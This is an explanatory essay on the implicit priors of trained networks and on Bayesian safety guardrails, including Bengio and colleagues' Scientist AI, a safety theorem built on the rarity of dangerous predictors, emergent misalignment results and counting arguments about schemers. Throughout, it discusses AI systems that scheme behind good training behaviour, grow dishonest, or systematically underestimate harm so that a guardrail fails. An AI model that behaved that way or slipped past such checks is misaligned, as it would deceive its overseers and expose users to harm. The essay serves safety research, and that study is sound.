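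In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) took one pre-trained language model, BERT, and trained it 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final classifier and in the order of the examples. On the ordinary test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also tested them on pairs in which the second sentence swaps the subject and object of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

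A held-out score measures one trained network, not the training procedure that produced it. To apply the 3/n rule to the procedure, n must be the number of independent training runs. A hundred runs without a failure put an upper bound of about 3% on the share of bad runs, even if each network answered millions of questions correctly.

Pre-training loss has the same weakness. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023), Liu, Xie and colleagues used simplified datasets on which they could train different language models to the same, statistically optimal loss. The models still performed differently on later tasks, depending on their size, the training algorithm, and how long training continued after the loss stopped falling. The flatness of the loss around a model's parameters predicted performance on these tasks when the loss itself could not, so the optimiser's bias was still selecting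 among models with equal loss.

These experiments used models that are small by current standards, and later evidence is mixed. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pre-training runs of language models with up to 410 million weights and found that training mostly went the same way for every seed, with a few outliers. That is reassuring about typical behaviour on standard measures, but it is little evidence about inputs that those measures leave out. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that more pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning. After the same kind of instruction training, a model with a billion weights did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks when it had been pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion.

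In all these cases the differences arose by accident, and a tester who thought of the right inputs could find them. But cryptographic results show that someone who controls training can plant some kinds of behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

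## Would an explicit Bayesian prior do better?

A trained network is a single function, and its outputs don't show how many other functions fitted the training data equally well. Some researchers therefore want to write down an explicit prior and keep the whole posterior instead of the one function training finds, but others think this would change very little.

The two sides debated this question in the comments under *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The paper, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, describes a family of AI systems with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the paper, hopes to use Bayesian inference to predict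 harm reliably.

The critic in this exchange appears to be Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. (In a related thread, another commenter calls him Ryan, and he cites his own work on measurement tampering, a subject Greenblatt has published on.) He argued that the Bayesian part of Bengio's plan adds little. If the prior is the one that neural networks already have, a Bayesian learner should behave much like an ensemble of ordinary networks. If some other prior is better, ordinary training could approximate it with a regulariser.

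Joar Skalse, another of the paper's authors, agreed that with the network's own prior the two would be very similar in the limit of a large ensemble. He thought an explicit method might still approximate the posterior with fewer resources, make guarantees easier to prove, handle very improbable events better, and have a prior that people can read and change. He added that all this was speculation without a concrete algorithm.

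### One network, five networks and a posterior

A *Bayesian neural network* has an explicit prior over its weights, usually a bell curve, and predicts by averaging over the posterior. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a large network, so practitioners approximate it. A simpler method is an *ensemble*, which averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starts.

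In the three-bit example with the biased prior, a single trained network will probably implement the copying rule. It then returns 1 on the unseen input 110 without indicating any uncertainty, whereas the posterior probability of 1 is 17/19, or 89%. An ensemble of five posterior samples often does no better, because all five return 1 with probability (17/19)⁵, or 57%, and the ensemble then shows no uncertainty either.

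Missing a low-probability theory matters most when that theory predicts a disaster. Suppose theory A has a posterior probability of 0.999 and predicts a one-in-a-million risk from some action, while theory B has a probability of 0.001 and predicts a risk of one half. The averaged risk is about 0.0005, or 500 times A's estimate. Five samples from the posterior would miss B 99.5% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of including it.

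In the discussion under *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, Greenblatt accepts that N networks can only bound probabilities down to about 1/N, but argues that other problems will arise first. One is the hypothesis "there will be harm whenever humans wouldn't understand what is going on", which he expects to have a fairly high probability. If its weight is 1%, the estimated risk of every action that humans don't understand is at least 1%, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.1% will block all of those actions.

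Skalse responds to the worry about paralysis by arguing that hypotheses can differ in detail and still agree on what matters. A random building may have less than a one-in-a-million chance of having any particular floor plan, but it almost certainly has a door. This argument works when the plausible hypotheses agree on the question at hand. Greenblatt's pessimistic hypothesis disagrees with the others on the question the guardrail has to answer, so only a prior or data that count against that hypothesis would help.

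An explicit prior has one clear advantage over sampling. Comparing B with A requires only the ratio of their priors and the ratio of their likelihoods. If B's prior probability is a thousandth of A's and they fit the data equally well, the posterior odds are a thousand to one in favor of A, which can be calculated without training 3,000 networks. With an implicit prior, the ratio of the priors is unknown. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent* (Bengio and others, 2024) uses explicit posteriors to search for hypotheses that are both plausible and cautious, and uses these hypotheses to derive bounds on harm. The announcement describes the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

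### Does the exact posterior predict better?

Bayes' rule gives the best predictions on average if the prior and the likelihood are right. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, with an image network on CIFAR-10 and a network that classified film reviews. They sampled weights from a *tempered* posterior:

P_T(w | D) ∝ [P(D | w) · P(w)]^(1/T)

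At a temperature T of 1, this is the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures concentrate it around its peaks, as if the learner had seen the same evidence several times. In the three-bit example, setting T = 1/2 squares the 16-to-1 ratio between the copying rule and each rival, so the probability that 110 follows the rule rises from 89% to 99% (257/259).

Wenzel and colleagues found that the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD, and that "cold" posteriors with T well below 1 did much better, so something in the model was wrong. They suspected the prior, a bell curve, because networks drawn from it tended to assign most images to the same class. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020), Laurence Aitchison suggested that the problem was the likelihood instead. The makers of datasets such as CIFAR-10 keep images whose labels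 people agree on, so the labels are more reliable than the model assumes.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) then approximated the posterior far more closely, using *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* on 512 specialised chips. This method explores the weights by simulating a ball rolling over the loss surface. Their Bayesian networks predicted better than ordinarily trained networks and ensembles, and lowering the temperature hardly helped. They attributed most of the earlier effect to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of each image and so makes it unclear how often the image's label should count.

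They also compared predictions directly. Ensembles generalised well, but their predictive distributions differed from those of the near-exact posterior. The ensembles' distributions were about as close to the posterior's as those from a standard sampling method, and closer than those from standard variational inference. Greenblatt's equivalence is therefore roughly right for typical predictions, but the remaining differences could matter for a hypothesis with a weight of one in a thousand.

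More recent work hasn't produced a clear winner. Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, note that colder isn't always better and propose estimating the temperature from the data. That is a sensible way to improve predictions, but we can then no longer claim that the posterior follows from the stated prior and likelihood alone. In the image experiments by Wenger and colleagues, neither method was better on every measure. In the thread under *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a commenter recalled that Adam Gleave, as an intern at DeepMind in 2021, had put a Bayesian classifier on top of a large language model and found no improvement over ensembling on his tasks.

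### Why a better posterior can fail on new inputs

Skalse values Bayesian methods mainly for how they should handle inputs unlike the training data. He gives two examples: a network that learns to tell night from day instead of one tank from another, and an agent that learns to go right instead of collecting coins. In each case, several patterns fitted the data and the network relied too heavily on one of them. A learner that kept track of the alternatives should detect that they disagree.

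Experiments by Izmailov and colleagues count against this hope, because their near-exact posteriors did worse than ordinary networks on corrupted images. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained why in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. In a dataset such as MNIST, some pixels near the edge are black in every training image. A weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the data leave its posterior the same as its prior. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the weight to zero.

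Suppose there are 100 such weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and noise in a new image sets all 100 pixels to 0.5. In the Bayesian network, their combined effect on a hidden unit has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25), or 5, which can easily drown out the signal from the digit. In the network with weight decay, the effect is zero. (Without weight decay, gradient descent would leave these weights at their starting values, so an ensemble that started from the same wide bell curve would have the same fault.)

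The Bayesian network's predictions follow correctly from its prior, which gave the edge pixels the same chance of mattering as any others. No data contradicted this. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues got better results with a prior that makes small weights more likely in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. This supports Greenblatt's view that good behaviour on new inputs has to come from the prior. However, the improved prior depends on the training inputs, so it isn't strictly fixed in advance.

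Greenblatt's larger worry is about *schemers*, networks that behave well in training while pursuing a hidden aim. If nearly every network in the posterior is a schemer, their agreement doesn't show that they are honest. If a quarter are non-schemers, an ensemble of ten will include at least one of them 94% of the time, without any Bayesian methods. Skalse replies that he doesn't expect a posterior over agents to give much weight to non-schemers either, but that the world model isn't supposed to be an agent. He agrees that guaranteeing it isn't one would take some further property, such as interpretability.

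### Could a regulariser do the same?

In the three-bit example, a regulariser could penalise each function by −ln P(f), which is 1.4 for the copying rule and 4.2 for each rival. Training would then always return the copying rule, because it has the lowest penalty of the functions that fit the data. The penalty ranks functions in the same order as the biased prior, but training would never return a rival, even though the rivals together have 3/19 of the posterior probability. Five regularised networks would all compute the same function, so the ensemble's predictions would be as certain as a single network's.

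Training has to include the right amount of randomness to recover the spread. Sample-then-optimise does this exactly for linear models, but no known method does so for deep networks. Gradient descent also has to be able to use the penalty. Weight size is easy to penalise, but Kolmogorov complexity is not, because no program can compute it in general. Greenblatt asks only for a prior that training can "vaguely reasonably approximate". A rough approximation is enough for good average accuracy, but not for a guarantee about improbable hypotheses.

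### Guarantees that don't need Bayes

Skalse illustrates the value of a world model with chess. Suppose a developer wants to be sure that no opponent can beat a chess program within a certain number of moves. Human testers might play many games and find no such defeat, but they could easily overlook a winning strategy. The developer could instead train a network to predict the rules of chess, measure the network's error rate, and formally verify that the chess program can't lose that quickly under the learned rules. If a real game contradicted those rules, the developer could shut the chess program down.

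This is a stronger guarantee because the rules of chess are much easier to learn than good play. But the bound on the error rate comes from ordinary statistics. By the 3/n rule, if three million tested positions produced no mistakes, the error rate would be at most about one in a million, whether or not the network was Bayesian. That bound applies only to positions from the same source as the test. A verifier may have to consider far more than a million positions, and a program that has learned to win may steer towards the ones where the learned rules are wrong, as Skalse himself points out.

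Bayesian learners have guarantees, such as Bushnaq's bound for changing inputs, and a safety theorem published in 2026 also starts from a Bayesian learner. These results apply to a real system only to the extent that it computes the posterior.

### A prior that people can read and edit

If the hypotheses are written out as a list, anyone can edit the prior. Deleting "copy, except on both" from the three-bit example and rescaling raises the posterior probability of the copying rule from 16/19 to 16/18, and the deleted function keeps probability zero whatever data is observed later. To do the same with an ordinary network, someone would first have to find every weight setting that computes the unwanted function.

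Greenblatt agrees that readable hypotheses would be very useful, but says that an ensemble of readable predictors would then be enough, without the Bayesian part. He thinks most of the difficulty is in telling whether a hypothesis predicts harm. For example, a network may accurately predict what a camera will show without revealing whether someone has tampered with the camera. Researchers call the task of getting such information out of a model *eliciting latent knowledge*. Skalse suggests training a model to predict the relevant hidden facts directly, but Greenblatt objects that this depends on how the model generalises to cases where people can't check the answer.

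Greenblatt seems right that most of the benefit would come from readability. But an ensemble of readable predictors would still leave its prior implicit, so its owner could inspect only the five hypotheses that came up.

### Training a network on samples from a chosen prior

Researchers can give an ordinary network an explicit prior by training it on problems drawn from that prior. Griffiths and colleagues describe an early version from 2020, in which McCoy and others used meta-learning to find starting weights suited to a simplified family of languages. A network that started from those weights could learn rules about syllables that its training examples never illustrated, while the same network with random starting weights could not.

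McCoy and Griffiths (2025) took this further in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They began with an explicit prior over *formal languages*, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as any number of As followed by the same number of Bs. The transfer has three steps:

1. Draw a formal language from the prior, and a few example strings from the language.
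2. Let the network learn from these examples by gradient descent.
3. Test it on further strings from the same language, adjust the starting weights so that the same learning would have worked better, and repeat with a new language.

Training on tens of thousands of languages produced starting weights that approximated the prior. McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 formal languages. With few examples, it learned them about as well as the Bayesian model did, and far better than a network with random starting weights. It could also learn from roughly 8.5 million words of English that adults had spoken to children, which was too much data for the Bayesian model to handle. On English, its advantage over the randomly initialized network was small, as expected when there is enough data to override a prior.

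These results show that the network learns like the Bayesian model on the languages tested. Showing that it has the same prior is harder. Let P be the probability that the designer's prior gives to a set of examples, and Q the probability that the network's successive predictions give to it. On languages drawn from the designer's prior, the network's prequential score is worse than the ideal score by the average of log₂(P/Q). If that average is close to zero, the network gives nearly enough probability to everything the designer considered likely.

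The average score is much less informative about what the designer excluded. Suppose the network behaves as if it had put 99% of its prior where the designer did and the other 1% on languages the designer gave zero probability. Its score would be worse by only −log₂ 0.99, or 0.015 bits per language, which any other small error in the transfer would hide. Test languages drawn from the designer's prior wouldn't show which languages received the missing 1%. But given data from one of the excluded languages, the network could learn it. This flexibility is useful for English, which the designer's prior doesn't describe well, but it means a hard bias may become a soft one in the transfer without anyone noticing.

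### The Scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal for an explicit prior comes from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their *Scientist AI* would explain the world without acting in it. One component, the world model, generates theories that could explain the data, and the other, the inference machine, answers questions with probabilities. Used as a guardrail, it would estimate the risk of an action that another AI had proposed:

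P(harm | action, D) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) · P(theory | D), summed over theories

If the estimate exceeded a limit people had chosen, the guardrail would block the action. With theories A and B from earlier, the estimate would be 0.0005 instead of 0.000001.

The prior favours theories with short descriptions, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to favour honest theories over ones with hidden agendas. One reason to expect this is that a hidden agenda takes extra bits to describe. If it adds 20 bits, the dishonest theory starts with about a millionth of the honest one's probability, and that ratio holds as long as both predict the data equally well. But there may be up to 2²⁰ (about a million) agendas of that length, so the dishonest theories together could be as probable as the honest one. A strong simplicity bias was too weak in the seven-bit example for the same reason.

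Nobody could sum over every theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the posterior. One candidate is the *GFlowNet*, a type of network from Bengio's institute, Mila, that generates objects with probability proportional to a chosen score. If the score is a theory's prior times its likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet generates each theory with exactly its posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues stress that their training objective has a single optimal solution and that more computing power makes training more likely to come close to it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio adds that convergence to this solution requires unlimited computation but not unlimited data.

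When computation is limited, the network's own implicit bias affects the answers again. Griffiths and colleagues distinguish two errors in this kind of system. The *approximation error* is the gap between the true posterior and the simpler distribution used in its place. The *amortization error* arises because a network learns from examples to produce that distribution, instead of calculating it separately for each question. In the seven-bit problem there are about 4 × 10⁵⁶ possible training sets of 64 labelled inputs. An inference network could be trained on only a tiny fraction of them, and its answers for the rest would depend on how its architecture and optimiser make it generalise.

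The errors are also likely to be largest on unusual questions. Griffiths and colleagues describe an experiment in which a very small inference network learned to combine priors with evidence. Like people, it was much more accurate on the kinds of problem that had been common in its training than on unfamiliar ones. Questions about unprecedented catastrophes are unfamiliar almost by definition. Bengio and colleagues propose to train the Scientist AI to estimate how much to trust its own outputs, but a trained network would produce that estimate too.

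Explicit scores make some of these errors easy to catch. A developer can multiply the prior by the likelihood for any two theories the network generates, then check that the network produces them in the right proportions. But this check covers only theories that someone has thought to score. If the network never generates theory B, the estimated risk can be 500 times too low even when every ratio among the other theories is correct. Whether the network generates B depends on its implicit prior as well as the written one.

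## Can a safety argument rest on dangerous networks being rare?

The Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 would use a neural network to approximate a Bayesian posterior, and nobody knows in advance where that network would be wrong. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that its errors are still very unlikely to add up to serious harm. They claim that dangerous networks are rare among random networks with the same training loss, and that training doesn't make them much more common. This is the clearest case so far of a safety guarantee that rests on an implicit prior.

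### Which Predictors count as dangerous

The design centres on the *Predictor*, Q, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The argument involves two distributions that are easy to confuse. P₀ is an explicit prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours short descriptions. Conditioning P₀ on the n records in the training data gives the posterior Pₙ, which the Predictor should learn to match. The initialisation distribution μ is the distribution over Predictors before training. A developer can write down P₀, but μ comes from the architecture and the initial weights, and the safety theorem depends on μ.

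Most text enters the training data only as a record that somebody said something. From a Flat Earth Society web page, the Predictor would learn that the society claimed the Earth accelerates upwards, and would have to estimate separately how likely the claim is. The aim is a network that explains human writing without imitating it. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for converting text into such records but don't provide a finished algorithm.

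A guardrail checks each answer before release. The designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight, and the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of H if the answer is released and if it isn't. It compares the two probabilities in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). An answer that raises the probability of H from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the log-odds by about 0.69. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer.

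The guardrail relies on the Predictor's own estimates, so harmful answers could get through if the Predictor keeps underestimating harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if its guarded answers, over the whole deployment, raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering. This definition uses probabilities from Pₙ, not real-world ones, so a Predictor that causes a disaster Pₙ can't predict doesn't count as dangerous. The argument also doesn't cover isolated honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, training data chosen to steer the posterior, or agents built on top of the Predictor. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the group's earlier work, objects that keeping a predictor free of agentic additions is "a governance commitment, not a property of the artifact".

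### The theorem and its proof

The training loss J measures how far Q is from Pₙ, and it is zero only when they are equal. At zero loss, the Predictor is safe as long as Pₙ's own guarded answers stay within the limit, which is a further assumption. But real training stops at some positive loss, and may pass through dangerous Predictors on the way. The theorem covers this case. It divides the possible values of J into narrow ranges of equal width, and calls all the Predictors in one range a *loss band*. It then uses two numbers:

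- *R_shell* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band under μ, before training.
- *C_bad* is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any step.

The proof takes four steps.

1. After t steps of training, the Predictor lies in exactly one band. The probability that it is dangerous is therefore the sum, over all bands, of P(band) × P(dangerous | band).
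2. By the definition of C_bad, P(dangerous | band) is at most C_bad times the band's dangerous share before training.
3. By the definition of R_shell, that earlier share is at most R_shell.
4. Each term in the sum is therefore at most P(band) × C_bad × R_shell, and the probabilities of the bands add up to one.

P(dangerous after t steps) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

If R_shell is one in a billion and training can raise the dangerous share by a factor of at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. Training moves nearly all the probability from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, but this doesn't affect the bound, because the same limit holds in every band.

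The bands matter because most random networks are too inaccurate to achieve anything, harmful or not. Hardly any can play chess, for example, but most of the very few that predict grandmasters' moves accurately could play well. Dangerous networks could likewise be rare among all random networks but common among accurate ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that they need the stronger claim, that dangerous networks are rare among accurate ones.

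Formally, C_bad only has to be finite, and it almost always is. No share can exceed 100%, so training can't multiply a share of one in a billion by more than a billion. But if C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 100% and would rule nothing out. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the sizes of C_bad and the share it multiplies, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be directly computed in practice.

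LawZero, the non-profit organisation behind the work, describes the paper as a formal case resting on assumptions in its press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). But its explainer, *The Case for Scientist AI*, concludes that "SAI training does not produce a schemer", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

### The case for two small numbers

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as the guardrail of a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at first. For H to happen, the guardrail might have to misjudge about 100 critical turns with each of 100 users, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.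 They say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is the actual share of Predictors that make the whole pattern of errors, whether or not the errors are independent.

An appendix gives a geometric version of the argument, treating a Predictor's deviation from Pₙ as an arrow in a space of d dimensions, roughly one for each question the Predictor might receive. Only m of these dimensions matter for H. If the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, those m dimensions contain on average m/d of its squared length, and a much larger fraction is extremely unlikely when d is large. For example, if 10,000 of a million dimensions matter for H, the average is 1%, and the probability of reaching 2% is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ by the appendix's formula.

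The case for a small C_bad rests on *consequence-invariance*, the rule that training may not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for what its answers bring about in the world. LawZero's explainer compares the danger to a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then throws the match. The rule lets the Predictor learn to forecast the effects of its answers, but it bars developers from, for instance, choosing between saved versions by how accurate they were after deployment. Bengio and colleagues argue that, without such feedback, training would concentrate on the few dangerous Predictors in a band only by accident, if something the optimiser does respond to, such as the gradient or the curvature of the loss, happened to be correlated with danger.

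Bengio and colleagues also give a formal version of the argument, based on symmetry. Training must treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a relabelling of future outcomes that leaves P₀ unchanged. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecasts influence which way it goes. A Predictor that is symmetric about 0 can't push the number towards +5 from every starting point, because any pull towards +5 on one side comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other. As they point out, it could still push the number towards 0, which the symmetry leaves in place. This part of the argument gives no protection against a harmful outcome that every such symmetry leaves in place.

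### Errors with a common cause

A slight dependence between errors is enough to invalidate the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Suppose one Predictor in a million has an internal feature that makes it underestimate the risk in all 10,000 critical turns, while the others make each error independently 1% of the time. Any single error still occurs in about 1% of Predictors, so measuring the errors one by one would not reveal the dependence. But the probability that all 10,000 errors occur together is now about one in a million.

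Neural networks do have features that affect many answers at once. The best-known evidence is *emergent misalignment*, in which further training on a narrow set of bad examples changes a language model's behaviour in unrelated areas. Jan Betley and others reported it in 2025 after training models on code with security flaws. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), they found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The broad effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

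The effect extends to honesty, which matters most for a Predictor. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Shifting the model's internal signals along one direction associated with honesty then improved both of these quite different kinds of behaviour. Depending on the method, the honesty score rose to between 74.6% and 79.4%, and the misaligned rate fell to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

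*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces the broad change to a small set of internal directions that existed before the narrow training. Training on four unrelated kinds of bad data involved the same set. Blocking these directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without narrow training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

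This is a problem for the geometric argument, because the relevant d is the number of ways in which a network's errors can vary independently. That number can't exceed the number of weights, and it may be far smaller than the number of questions. If errors vary in only 100 independent ways, one of which is harmful, the average fraction is still 1%, but the probability of reaching 2% is about 16% instead of 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. Bengio and colleagues concede more generally that their estimate can collapse if the harmful deviations line up with flat directions of the loss, where a band contains most of its volume.

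Some evidence suggests that broad misalignment does have this kind of advantage. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared broadly misaligned models with models that had learned only the narrow task, and found that the general solution was measurably more stable and more efficient. According to an earlier post on the work, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they had to penalise changes to the model's behaviour in other areas to get a model that gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally. A commenter on the post suggests that a change of personality is easier to learn because it applies to every input, whereas a narrow policy has to detect when it applies.

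Changing the optimiser's schedule doesn't seem to remove the preference. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned in general at a similar or lower training loss. They could also use the model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict its detailed alignment scores afterwards, which suggests that much of the bias was already in the pre-trained model.

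The phenomenon may be less robust than these papers imply. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the broad misalignment, but found that it was very sensitive to small details of the data. Differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure it almost at once. When the lengths were equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

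Even the stronger findings don't transfer directly to the Predictor. All these models had first learned to imitate people, and were then trained on data that were harmful in at least one area. A Bayesian might draw the same broad conclusion from such data, since someone who writes insecure code without comment is more likely to be careless or malicious elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid imitation, so they don't start the Predictor from a pre-trained language model. Emergent misalignment therefore counts against the assumption that errors are independent, and against confidence in anyone's intuition about what networks will learn. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected, and the case for a small R_shell rests on similar intuitions.

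Bengio and colleagues also give another reply to the worry about common causes. Training must give a minimum weight to questions about harm, so a feature that lowered every harm estimate would raise the loss. The Predictor must also give consistent probabilities to paraphrases, contradictions and the intermediate steps of an explanation, which makes a false estimate harder to sustain. This reply works well for a feature as crude as general recklessness, which ordinary training should remove.

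This answer is weaker against a feature that acts only in critical cases. Suppose questions about harm have 1% of the weight in training, and one in 10,000 of them is critical. An error of 5 nats on every critical question then adds only 0.000005 nats to the average loss, so the dangerous Predictor stays in practically the same loss band as honest ones. Such a feature has to recognise the critical cases, which makes it more complex and presumably rarer, though nobody knows by how much.

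### C_bad and the optimiser's own bias

Drawing random networks until one falls into a given loss band is a form of Guess and Check. R_shell is therefore the largest share of dangerous networks that Guess and Check would find in any band, and C_bad measures how far real training departs from Guess and Check. Researchers who compare gradient descent with random sampling on images ask the same question about networks that generalise well.

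Their results don't show how large C_bad is. In the experiment with a million trained networks, the two methods agreed closely when the labels were clean and much less when some were wrong. But the experiment could only compare functions common enough to appear in the samples, and no function from a set with a share of one in a billion would probably have appeared.

Even a simple model can have a large C_bad without any signal that points towards danger. The earlier example had two weights with equal starting variances and step sizes in the ratio 4 to 1. Its trained prediction on the new input (1, 0) has mean 1.6 and variance 0.68. For random weights that fit, the mean is 1 and the variance is 0.5. The table counts a prediction as "dangerous" when it exceeds a limit.

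| Dangerous if the prediction exceeds | Share among random weights that fit | Share after training | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.23% | 4.5% | 19 |
| 4 | 0.0011% | 0.18% | 160 |
| 6 | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 62,000 |

Neither the loss nor the step sizes depend on the new input, so the concentration is accidental in the sense that Bengio and colleagues mean. The concentration also grows as the dangerous set becomes rarer. Rarity still helps, because the share after training falls from row to row. From the first row to the last, however, the share among random weights falls by a factor of about three billion, while the share after training falls by a factor of only about a million. Someone who shows that R_shell is tiny therefore can't simply assume that C_bad will stay the same.

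Bengio and colleagues allow C_bad to be well above one. They expect its logarithm to grow with m, the number of errors that have to fit together, rather than with d, which is much larger. If m is 10,000, C_bad could be e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴³, which is more than enough to cancel the 10⁻⁸⁵⁰ in the geometric example. Their argument would still hold with a factor that large only if d were far larger than a million, and shared features would make d smaller.

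They suggest that adding noise to training might spread Predictors more evenly within a band, though they say its effect on C_bad still needs study. For readers who doubt the condition on C_bad, they also offer a simpler result: with enough computation the Predictor approaches Pₙ, and it then inherits whatever safety Pₙ has. That result doesn't depend on C_bad, but it doesn't apply to a Predictor whose training stopped at a positive loss, as it will for any Predictor that is actually built.

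### Counting schemers

An older argument in AI safety uses the same form of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. It is a *counting argument*, one of several arguments the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined in a 2023 report on whether training may produce schemers, systems that behave well in order to gain power later. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour during training serves nearly all of them. Far fewer goals make a system genuinely well behaved. So there seem to be far more schemers than non-schemers among the systems that do well in training.

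Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the counting argument would also prove that neural networks can't generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new inputs than succeed, yet trained networks usually succeed. They argue that the counting argument assumes every possibility is equally probable (the principle of indifference), and that nothing justifies this assumption for an AI system's goals.

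In the seven-bit problem, the probability of finding the true function depends heavily on the measure. It is extremely low if every function counts equally, but under a strong enough simplicity prior the true function is far more probable than all the functions that fit the data by chance combined. Belrose and Pope are therefore right that simply counting functions does not tell us what training produces.

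One reply is that overfitting is rare only because engineers worked for years on techniques to prevent it, and nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This is partly true. Networks can generalise without regularisers, but their standard components are the result of a long process of selection.

A stronger answer is to count programs or weight settings instead of functions. This can explain why networks generalise while still leaving reason to worry about schemers. A function that memorises 64 arbitrary labels needs about 64 extra bits of description, so it is very improbable under a simplicity prior. A schemer might need only enough extra bits to state its goal, perhaps 20, because it could work out how to behave from that goal. It would also pass the held-out tests that an overfitted network fails. The success of deep learning is therefore good evidence against overfitting but much weaker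 evidence against scheming. However, nobody has measured how many bits a hidden goal would add in a real network, and Belrose and Pope also doubt that networks have inner goals separate from their behaviour.

Bengio and colleagues also argue by counting that R_shell is small. They count patterns of error among random Predictors in a band and find that few sustain a particular harm. Carlsmith counts goals, each of which produces a whole pattern of errors. If errors arise separately, 10,000 of them will almost never combine to sustain the harm, but if one hidden goal can produce all 10,000, the share of Predictors that are dangerous depends on how often that goal arises.

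Bengio and colleagues' formula also accounts for Carlsmith's point that schemers could have many different goals, because it multiplies the probability of one harmful pattern by the number of such patterns. If each pattern has a share of 10⁻¹² and a million patterns would cause H, the dangerous share could be as high as one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect the number of patterns to be small compared with the sparsity that high dimensions provide. They argue that this is plausible but do not measure it.

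Belrose and Pope's objection to indifference also applies here, because giving every direction of error the same probability is no better justified than giving every goal the same probability. Bengio and colleagues concede that their estimate fails if the harmful directions take up a disproportionate share of the volume. Generalisation shows how badly a uniform count can mislead, since trained networks regularly find functions that would be almost impossible to find if every function were equally likely.

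## How could a claim about what training excludes be tested?

The safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues depends on R_shell, the largest share of dangerous networks in any loss band before training, and C_bad, the limit on how far training can multiply that share. They suggest several experiments that can provide evidence about both numbers, but concede that these experiments can refute the claim that R_shell is small and can't by themselves certify it.

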